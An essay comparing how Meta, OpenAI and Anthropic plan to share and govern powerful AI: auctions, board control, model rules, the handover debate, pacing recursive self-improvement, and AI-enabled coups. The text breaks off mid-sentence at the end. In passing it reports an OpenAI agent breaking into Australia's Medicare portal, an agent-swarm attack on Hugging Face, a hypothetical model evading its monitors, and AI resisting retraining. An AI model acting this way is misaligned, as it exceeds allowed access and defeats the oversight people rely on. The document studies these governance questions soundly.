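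The companies pay for free use in different ways. Meta relies on its advertising business, and announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to choose which advertisements to show them. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in the United States on ChatGPT's free version and on Go, a cheaper plan at $8 a month. A month later, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements.

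Advertising probably lets a company serve more people who can't pay, which fits what Zuckerberg and Altman say they want. It also gives the company a reason to keep people talking and to learn what they might buy. Without ads, Anthropic avoids that conflict of interest, but its free users bring in no money unless they later subscribe, so it has less reason to be generous with them. This is consistent with Amodei's vision, which promises individuals much less than theirs.

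Cheaper models are another way to serve more people. Meta's Muse Ember scored 36 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 44 for Muse Wonder, and cost about a fiftieth as much per task. If Meta ran its free agents on Ember instead of Wonder, they could do about fifty times as many tasks for the same money. But a free user in a dispute with somebody using Muse Wonder would be at a disadvantage, like the tenant against the landlord.

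### Whom would Meta's auction favour?

Zuckerberg proposes a "dynamic auction" of extra compute for people who want more than the free version. He says it will guarantee everyone the lowest possible price and put the capacity to whatever use "people collectively find most valuable". He doesn't explain the rules, but both claims could be true of a common kind of auction in which every winner pays the highest losing bid.

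Suppose Meta has three hours of a powerful agent's time to sell tonight, and five customers want one hour each.

| Bidder | Most they would pay |
|---|---|
| Bank | $40 |
| Game studio | $25 |
| Law firm | $15 |
| Translator in Lima | $6 |
| Student | $2 |

The bank, the studio and the law firm win, and each pays $6. That is far less than the bank was willing to pay, so the auction keeps prices down for the winners. The translator gets nothing, even if she needs the hour to finish a job that will pay her rent. This is Brandtzaeg's objection about purchasing power, since "most valuable" here means most valuable to people with money.

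Variable prices would help people who can wait. If the bank and the law firm need their agents during office hours, the price might drop to almost nothing at three in the morning, and the translator could run her long jobs then. A fixed monthly plan would not give her that discount. The auction would help her least with urgent work that other people also want done, such as responding to a lawsuit or a cyberattack.

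Meta would also decide how much compute to sell. If it offered a fourth hour in the example, the translator would win it, everyone would pay only the student's $2, and Meta's income would fall from $18 to $8. Meta would therefore earn more by withholding the hour, and it could use the chips for advertising or research instead. Competition would limit this, because customers could go to OpenAI or rent an open model elsewhere. But the free version has no such protection inside Meta. Meta can't auction the hours it gives away, and Zuckerberg sets no minimum for what free users will get.

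An auction can use credits instead of money. Feeding America, a network of American food banks, has distributed donated food this way since 2005. Food banks that serve more people in need receive more credits, so a poor district can outbid a rich one for the food it wants most. Meta could give each user an equal monthly allowance of credits for compute, to spend on small jobs or save for a large one. The translator could then outbid the bank on the night she most needed the agent.

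## Who has the last word over a company's models

Meta could run its auction on credits, but the translator in Lima can't force it to. Someone at each company makes such choices, along with much larger ones about which models to release and what to train them to do. How concentrated these decisions are depends on who can block a release, dismiss the chief executive or rewrite the rules for the AI's behaviour. Zuckerberg ultimately holds all three powers at Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic have given some of them to other people, who may or may not be able to use them in a crisis.

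### Zuckerberg and the directors he elects

Zuckerberg holds 60.6% of Meta's votes, according to *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026). He owns only 13% of the company, according to *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026). His shares carry ten votes each, while the shares ordinary investors buy carry one. Out of every 100 Meta shares, his 13 have 130 votes and the other 87 have 87, which gives him about 60% of the total.

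Shareholders elect Meta's directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive. The only people who could dismiss Zuckerberg therefore owe their seats to him.

Zuckerberg's majority of the votes would have shrunk if Meta had sold enough voting shares to pay for data centers. According to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026), Meta could have raised about $700 billion this way before he lost his majority. In October 2026, Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders, announced a new class of nonvoting shares, which Meta can sell without weakening his control. Zuckerberg's holding companies had enough votes to approve the change by themselves, in writing, so the other shareholders had no say. A committee of independent directors had unanimously recommended the change.

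In August, Zuckerberg wrote that it would be bad for him, Meta and the world if he or anyone else alone decided how superintelligence is deployed. In the essay Meta published, he promises Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them.

This would be an improvement on one person deciding alone, but it would bind Zuckerberg only as long as he accepted it. If the directors found that a new model gave too much help with biological weapons and refused to approve it, Zuckerberg could fix the model or try to change their minds. If he failed, he could use his votes to replace them with people who would approve it. Replacing them would delay the release and attract bad publicity and probably lawsuits, and the departing directors could tell the public why they had refused.

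The plan also covers only releases. Zuckerberg warns about companies that keep powerful models for themselves, but he mentions no role for the directors in deciding what Meta may do with unreleased models or what values it trains into its agents.

Zuckerberg could fix the main weakness by giving up his vote on a few board seats. An outside body could appoint the directors who review releases to fixed terms, and he could still elect the rest. He would lose some control over Meta's AI but little over its other businesses.

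### The foundation that controls OpenAI

OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, in October 2025. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the original non-profit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business but appoints and removes all of its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. OpenAI set out both powers in an agreement with California's attorney general.

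An internal group assesses the risks of each release and recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone he designates still makes the first decision on whether the model is safe enough. The committee's veto is useful only if its members learn about a problem in time. If staff discover three days before a release that the model can evade its monitors, and they tell only Altman, the committee may have no reason to step in.

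Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for these directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made two exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but can't vote.

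On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit, which then controlled the company directly, removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and investors demanded his return. He was back in four days, and most of the directors who had voted against him soon left.

The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it failed because a company without staff or money is worth very little. The same thing could happen today because employees and investors have even more to lose, and the foundation's own wealth now depends heavily on its stake in the business.

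However, the directors might do better in a dispute about a dangerous model. An independent review found that they had acted in 2023 because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. They also explained very little, which made it easy for employees to side with Altman. Many employees now doubt that the company's strongest models are safe to release, so they might support a committee that blocked one and explained why. Blocking a release also doesn't require the company to find a new leader.

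Elon Musk sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of abandoning the non-profit mission he had helped to fund. He asked for the restructuring to be undone and Altman to be removed. After a trial in California in spring 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. The decision left the foundation's powers unchanged and did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

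The agreement with California gives an elected official some influence over OpenAI, which fits Altman's promise of democratic decisions better than most of what the company has done. But OpenAI and the state could still renegotiate it. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask for changes. The committee would matter most in that situation, because investors might pay more for a company that no committee can stop.

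### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation and has been publicly listed since 19 November 2026. It divides control between its seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
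|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | 49.9% of the vote on general matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

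The trust can fill four of the seven seats on the board, and the founders' share determines who gets the other three. If the trust's four directors agreed, they could outvote the rest and dismiss Amodei as chief executive, whereas nobody at Meta could dismiss Zuckerberg.

A majority of the co-founders must also agree on how to use their share of the votes. Otherwise, those votes follow the split in the public's Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Amodei therefore needs the support of other founders, though one of them is his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair.

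In early October, before Anthropic went public, the trust had filled only three of its four board seats, which left it without a majority of the six directors. LessWrong contributor loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie. If the trust's three directors had voted against the other three, Amodei would have decided the matter, unless he had a conflict of interest. He presumably would have had one in a vote on his own dismissal, but not in every vote on releasing a model.

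*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence Claude mainly through the directors they choose. According to loops, Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This gives the trust's directors a chance to object.

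It is less clear who decides on an ordinary release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement for Anthropic to leave such decisions to the board. In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A majority of directors could presumably order management to hold a model back. But OpenAI has stated in writing that its committee can do so, and Anthropic would have a stronger check if it did the same.

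### How people could change or remove the trust

The trust's independence also depends on how easily others can get rid of it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority grows over time, as the technology becomes more powerful.

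Such a failsafe is sensible if, for example, the trustees become corrupt or incompetent. But it also lets investors remove trustees who are doing their job. If the trust's directors blocked a model worth $50 billion a year, the investors who wanted that money would have the most reason to vote against the trust.

The public offering has changed who can override the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can do so if they act together. This protects the trustees from outside investors, who can't remove them without the founders, but it also lets the people the trust is supposed to check override it.

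OpenAI's employees had no formal vote when they forced their board to take Altman back in 2023, but Anthropic's employees would have one in a similar crisis. Whether that vote makes Anthropic safer depends on what its employees want. Their shares could make them rich, but many of them joined because they were worried about AI, and some would probably support a trust that stopped a dangerous release.

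Outsiders have found it hard to judge these arrangements because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement by early October. loops argued that Anthropic should publish it because the public has an interest in knowing who governs increasingly capable AI.

The trust will eventually matter more than the founders because its share has no expiry date, while theirs ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained at their company for 90 days. From then on, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, board members will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. A trust with five seats would still choose most of the board. In October, the trustees were the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, the security expert Richard Fontaine, the economist Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty. Trustees choose their own successors,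 so neither American voters nor the other members of Amodei's proposed coalition would have any say.

The law on public benefit corporations adds only a weak check. Experts told ABC News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. If the company released a risky model, it could argue that the model would help to cure diseases, and it would be hard to prove in court that its directors had weighed the benefits wrongly. Delaware law also gives the right to sue over how directors weigh these benefits only to shareholders with a large enough stake, not to people harmed by a model. For a listed company, $2 million in shares is enough.

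### The written rules for Claude and ChatGPT

The companies also write rules for the AI itself, and some of these concern power. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how it wants Claude to think and behave. Anthropic shares Ball's fear that rulers with AI could do without people's cooperation. It therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that rulers have always needed, and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

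Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by asking how people are gaining power, whether anyone can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. It can readily help a candidate write a campaign speech, for example, but should not help an official postpone an election and hide the reason. Most cases call for judgement, but Anthropic sets a few absolute limits. One is that Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, however persuasive the argument.

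Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight of AI. Claude may refuse a task and say why, but it should not lie, sabotage its work or resist retraining. When people disagree about what oversight requires, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say.

The two instructions conflict if Anthropic's own leaders abuse their power. Suppose they decided, through the company's official processes, that Claude should secretly help one party win an election. Claude should refuse, but if the leaders then trained a new version that would agree, Claude should not try to stop them. Anthropic has good reason to accept this weakness, since an AI that could block its own retraining might also block the correction of a dangerous mistake. The refusal would still be useful because retraining takes time and involves many employees, any of whom could object or tell the public.

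The January constitution is also limited to Claude models for general use, and Anthropic said that some of its specialised models did not fully fit it. A government or an internal research team might use such a model, and rules about power matter most for these users.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's most basic rules come first, and neither businesses that build on its models nor users can override them. In the 2025 editions, OpenAI promised not to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or eroding participation in civic life. It also wanted humanity to control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped.

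Both companies' written policies forbid many of the same abuses. But OpenAI's red lines are mostly promises about what the company will allow, and they don't single out OpenAI as a possible culprit. Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help with such abuses even if Anthropic asks. This protects better against a corrupt executive, but it relies more on the model's judgement. If Claude wrongly decided that a lawful government programme was a power grab, it might refuse to help with something that voters had chosen.

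Each company can rewrite its own document. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world for their views in 2025 and changed parts of the Model Spec in response, but it chose which suggestions to accept. Instead of detailed rules on power, Meta offers Zuckerberg's principle that agents should serve their users' goals, and it could change that too. Publication helps in all three cases because outsiders can see when a company weakens its rules, though they can't see whether it has trained its internal models on different ones.

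### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the companies argued publicly about whether people should have the last word at all. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, who said some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. This is evidence of what some employees think, not of company policy. Mills also mentions a product slide, several years old and revealed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", though the phrase could easily have been a joke.

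Amodei's public statements are better evidence of his own position, and they are mixed. In February he told the New York Times that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He has also said that AI systems might lead scientific research and direct human assistants. But he expects many cases in which people should stay in charge even if AI would make better decisions. *Machines of Loving Grace* mentions an economy in which AI systems distribute resources as only one possibility.

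After the report appeared, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026). He wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. An Anthropic spokesperson had already told Mills that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine it.

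Amodei's distinction works well for the car, where the passenger chooses the destination and the AI only decides when to brake. But many decisions are both tasks and acts of government. If a hospital has one free bed and two patients who need it, the task of assigning the bed is also a ruling on who gets care. An AI that distributed a country's resources would be governing by almost any definition, so the passage about this in his 2024 essay is harder to reconcile with the denial than his remarks about cars and medicine.

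People can gradually lose control to AI without voting to give it up, so it may help to ask who sets the goal and whether anyone can still reverse the decision. A town that lets AI time its traffic lights can return to the old timings the next day. If it lets AI write its budget for 20 years, it may still have the legal right to reject the budget, but by then nobody at the town hall may know how to write another.

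Rival executives took the opposite side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Ball calls the belief that a handover is coming "the silent consensus". He told Mills that the belief is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that only some of them think a handover would be good. Someone who predicts a handover may still work to prevent it, and reports about what employees believe can easily obscure this.

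Meta's published position is less firm than Wang's. In the essay, Zuckerberg writes that letting an AI system direct its own goals "is not inherently harmful by itself" if the balance of power still favours people. He expects developers to let AI systems direct research on themselves, and Wang could reply that this is very different from handing over society. But Amodei draws a similar distinction between tasks and government, so the companies disagree less than their slogans suggest.

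Wang's demand that people stay in charge also doesn't specify which people. Zuckerberg could fully meet it by making every important decision about Meta's superintelligence himself, without giving the company's three billion users a vote.

### Checks from outside the companies

On 29 September 2026, executives from the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. Zuckerberg, Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were among the roughly 20 guests. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the document encourages companies to adopt internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which Zuckerberg said means each company's own board.

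No public authority receives the reports, and the commitment includes no penalties. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, promised "consequences" for companies that break it but did not say what they would be. Görgen, who is very critical of the agreement, argues that it turned the industry's self-regulation into government policy.

An honest outside audit would still be useful, but how useful depends on who reads it. At Meta, the auditor would report to directors whom Zuckerberg elects. At OpenAI, the auditor would report to directors whom the foundation chooses, and at Anthropic to a board on which the trust chooses most of the members. A damning report would therefore have the least effect at Meta, where the chief executive is hardest to remove.

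Görgen also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a joint standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Among other things, it would define how companies report incidents. Outsiders might want to write that definition themselves, given how OpenAI handled a recent incident. The company learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, through a public mailbox.

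The state laws that OpenAI supports go further because they are binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

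These laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing and follow their published safety plans. California defines critical incidents largely by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an intrusion like the one in Australia might not count. The fines are also small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026.

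California's protection for whistleblowers may matter more than the fines. The engineers who warned a chief executive are the most likely to know that the warning was ignored, and a director or trustee can act only after someone tells them. An employee at OpenAI or Anthropic could report to people with the power to stop a release. Zuckerberg can replace Meta's directors, so state officials and the press would matter more there.

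None of these state laws gives a regulator routine power to approve each model before release. The federal government has already blocked models without such a law, cutting off Anthropic's customers from Fable and Mythos in June. Amodei's proposed legislation would also let the government block risky training. For now, federal officials can sometimes overrule all three chief executives, but nobody outside the government can predict when or on what grounds.

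## What each vision implies if one developer pulls ahead

Boards, courts and regulators usually need weeks or months to act. That may be too slow if AI systems take over most AI research, because one developer could get far ahead before anyone outside the company noticed.

In this process, recursive self-improvement, a developer sets thousands of copies of its best model to work on AI research. The copies suggest changes to the training method, write the code, run experiments and keep whatever works. The developer uses the results to train a better model, and copies of that model begin the next round. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this is the main reason AI has advanced much faster since about summer 2026. In his November sequel, he describes a spectrum. At one end, developers use models to speed up the mathematics on their chips, as they have for years. At the other,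 which he calls "full RSI", models would build their own successors without people intervening in the process or understanding it. He says AI can't yet do this.

The loop could speed up or slow down, and nobody knows which is more likely. If the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the developer finishes four rounds in less than two years. If each later round instead takes 50% longer than the one before, because the easy discoveries are gone, four rounds take more than eight years.

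A promise to share superintelligence is easiest to keep while rivals have similar models, since customers can leave a company that breaks it. If one developer were far ahead, its customers would have no comparable model to switch to.

### Zuckerberg's concession

Zuckerberg raises this problem himself in the essay published by Meta. He imagines a self-improving system that gets 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. It could run on a small fraction of the world's chips and still have more "effective compute" (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it) than everyone else combined.

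Suppose a laboratory has a share *s* of the world's physical compute, and its algorithms are *k* times as efficient as everyone else's. Its effective compute is *s* × *k*. Everyone else has 1 − *s*, with an efficiency of 1. The laboratory's share of the total is therefore

*sk* / (*sk* + 1 − *s*).

With 1% of the chips and *k* = 100, this is 1/(1 + 0.99), or about half, so Zuckerberg's example works. A lab with 20% of the chips would need to be only four times as efficient to reach half.

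A laboratory could gain such an advantage by keeping its discoveries secret. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a laboratory with 20% of the chips and a secret one-year lead would hold 60% of the world's effective compute (0.2 × 6 = 1.2, compared with 0.8 for everyone else). At the slower threefold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found in prices, it would hold 43%. The table uses the sixfold rate.

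| Secret lead | Efficiency (*k*) | Share with 1% of chips | With 8% | With 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 1.3 | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| Six months | 2.4 | 2% | 18% | 38% |
| One year | 6 | 6% | 34% | 60% |
| Two years | 36 | 27% | 76% | 90% |

By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI was using about 8% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. At today's pace of research, a lead of a few months would leave it with far less than half of the world's effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms. But recursive self-improvement could speed up research. If research went five times as fast, a two-month lead would equal ten months at today's pace, and a laboratory with 20% of the chips would hold 53% of effective compute instead of 25%.

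Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do, which is a reason to take *k* seriously. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold for a frontier model under California's SB 53. Inspectors who counted only chips could therefore miss a large lead. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If he is right, a laboratory with 1% of the world's chips would struggle to become 100 times as efficient as the rest, while one with 20% would have a better chance.

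The formula treats everyone else as a single bloc, but a laboratory with 40% of the effective compute would be well ahead of ten rivals with 6% each. It also assumes that the secret is kept, while Zuckerberg writes that competitors copy most innovations within months. Finally, it measures the amount of computing rather than the quality of the resulting model. A hundred average chess players working together can't beat a grandmaster, and a laboratory with a small share of compute but a much better model might still outperform its rivals on the tasks that mattered.

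A large share of effective compute also wouldn't by itself give a laboratory power over people. The laboratory would still need electricity, factories and somebody willing to carry out its plans. If it rented its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, the owner could switch them off if it realised in time what was happening. A government could do the same to any laboratory. Passing 50% therefore wouldn't immediately let a laboratory take over the world, but the further its share rose above 50%, the less Zuckerberg could rely on everyone else to check it.

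### Meta joins the race

Zuckerberg believes that any laboratory that refuses to let its AI direct substantial compute toward self-improvement will fall behind, so Meta has to take part. He thinks the simplest way to keep a balance would be for several laboratories to reach this stage at about the same time, but he doubts that anyone can rely on their systems being benevolent. As a safeguard, he says people must direct the "significant majority of intelligence".

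In the next sentence, however, he promises people the significant majority of *compute*. The two can be very different. Suppose Meta gives 95% of its chips to users' agents and 5% to a self-improving system that is 100 times as efficient. That system then has 5/(5 + 0.95), or 84%, of Meta's effective compute, and users have 16%. To leave users with two thirds of effective compute, Meta could give the system only about 0.5% of its chips, which may be too little to keep up with rivals.

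Meta could solve this by passing each improvement on to users' agents immediately. If the agents always ran on the best algorithms, *k* would be 1, and 95% of the chips would provide 95% of the effective compute. The length of the delay therefore matters at least as much as the division of chips, and Zuckerberg doesn't limit it. A short limit would help prevent hoarding, but it would leave Meta very little time to find out whether an improvement was safe.

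Another weakness of Zuckerberg's reasoning about falling behind is that it applies equally to every other laboratory, so each joins the race because the others might. He says developers should coordinate if they see signs of harmful behaviour, but by then each would have made plans that assume it won't stop. An agreement made in advance would avoid this, but he has been the most reluctant of the three leaders to support one.

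### Does OpenAI still promise to help a rival?

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made the unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The company worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

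Altman's principles of April 2026 omit the assist clause, and *Their principles*, a commentary on the new list, concludes that the clause is gone. But omitting the clause from a new document doesn't repeal it. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, lists the clause and the rest of the Charter among the commitments that survived in 2025, and the non-profit's right to govern AGI once OpenAI builds it among those that didn't. The assist clause therefore probably remains formally in force, although Altman no longer mentions it.

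Even as written, the clause leaves OpenAI a lot of room. Amodei thinks powerful AI is likely within a year or two if trends hold, so Anthropic has arguably already met the trigger. But OpenAI judges whether a rival is value-aligned, how likely it is to succeed and whether it is ahead. If OpenAI is winning, or thinks it is, it never has to apply the clause. It is still competing hard with Anthropic and Google.

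If OpenAI kept the promise, it would reduce the pressure to rush but concentrate power. If Anthropic, with about 5% of the world's AI compute, had a one-year lead in algorithms, the formula would give it 24% of effective compute. If OpenAI then handed over its 8%, the joint project would hold 47%. In 2018 this concentration may have seemed acceptable for the sake of safety, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's current view that nobody should have the ring of power. By November 2026, he and Brockman preferred an agreement among developers on how much smarter than people AI can get. Such an agreement would keep several developers in business, but each would have to trust the others to obey it.

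### Anthropic wants both a lead and a speed limit

Amodei made his proposals for slowing down in two essays. In September he gave two reasons for them: the attack on Hugging Face and the acceleration he attributes to recursive self-improvement. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face attack, more capable but no better aligned, could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

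Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Anthropic promised to do so at once. Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with autocratic ones, as far as each side could verify them. Amodei thought even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

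In November, he turned this into an outline for legislation. It would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block models that posed an unacceptable risk. Its most original provision would limit the speed of self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and an expert agency could make the wait much longer.

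A waiting period interrupts the loop and limits how fast a lead can grow, but it doesn't make the developer share anything. During those 90 days, the developer could still use the model to write software, design products or look for weaknesses in other people's computers. The public would need a separate rule about release to share in the benefits.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of the 60- to 90-day wait. The median delay is about two months for the full automation of AI research and about three and a half to five months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. The ranges around these medians are very wide, and the estimates generously assume that the rule applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

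Anthropic has started with smaller measures. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, "as an experiment", and has put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that keeping to the 14-day wait throughout would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, and that postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

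The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer almost too small to discuss. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. If the company needs six more generations of Claude before AI becomes critically dangerous, as he supposes, the waits would add up to 84 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, which suggests that investors didn't expect the steps to be very costly. The steps still have some value as practice, and no law required them.

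The larger difficulty is slowing down without losing the lead that Amodei wants his democratic coalition to keep. In May, Anthropic estimated that lead at several months, so a law that delayed American developers by two months would use up only part of it. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September would erase the lead unless chip controls lengthened it considerably or China slowed down too. He wants to pursue both, and has welcomed a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But the two aims conflict, because China has less reason to slow down for a country that is trying to stay ahead of it.

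Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead America is likely to have. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, then negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race anyway. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because autocracies must not build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this.

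The same tension exists within the American industry. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a good practice and its competitors copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this means Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead on safety, and encouraging others to race too. He doesn't think that is a good trade if the safety practices at the "top" are still inadequate.

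### Does pacing disperse power or protect the leaders?

A limit on progress could help the companies already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but notes that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. The company already does much of the testing it wants the government to require, so new rules would cost its competitors more. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend regulation to their own advantage.

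On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. Collusion is a real risk. If the four companies privately agreed to release weaker models, their customers would pay the same price for a worse product, and none of the four would lose business to the others.

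American law generally treats asking the government for a rule differently from making a private agreement. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, and he acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that binds every developer would avoid most of this problem, because legislators rather than competitors would set the limit.

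Amodei had answered the broader charge in August, in a reply on X to the investor Gavin Baker. He called the choice between regulation and wide distribution a false one. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. He thinks AI tends to concentrate power anyway because it strongly rewards scale, and that open weights only shift some of the power to whoever has the most chips. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said his preferred form of pacing would slow the very best models but not those catching up.

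Whether pacing disperses power depends largely on which developers it slows. Suppose a challenger is 12 months behind the leader, and a rule slows the leader by three months a year. If the challenger is exempt, it catches up in four years. If the rule slows both equally, the challenger stays 12 months behind, and the rule legally protects the leader from being overtaken. Pacing that binds only the best models therefore disperses power, at least among companies rich enough to compete.

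Two other parts of Amodei's plan are evidence against the accusation of regulatory capture. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says that complying with a federal law should not shield AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would normally ask for limits on state laws and a shield from lawsuits. OpenAI wants a federal law that overrides state laws on the same risks.

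Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is harder to answer. Bank supervisors can work effectively alongside a bank's employees because the law puts them there and the government can impose large fines, whereas Anthropic can remove an evaluator it has invited in. Karpf adds that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers around them earn will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before the company collapsed. Amodei's November plan would make evaluators compulsory, so companies could no longer remove them at will, but it would address the pay gap only if somebody other than the companies paid the evaluators well.

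### How a few people could take control

Slower progress would also give outsiders more time to notice an attempt to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. Like Ball and Amodei, Forethought starts from rulers' dependence on other people, and it describes three ways in which AI could remove it:

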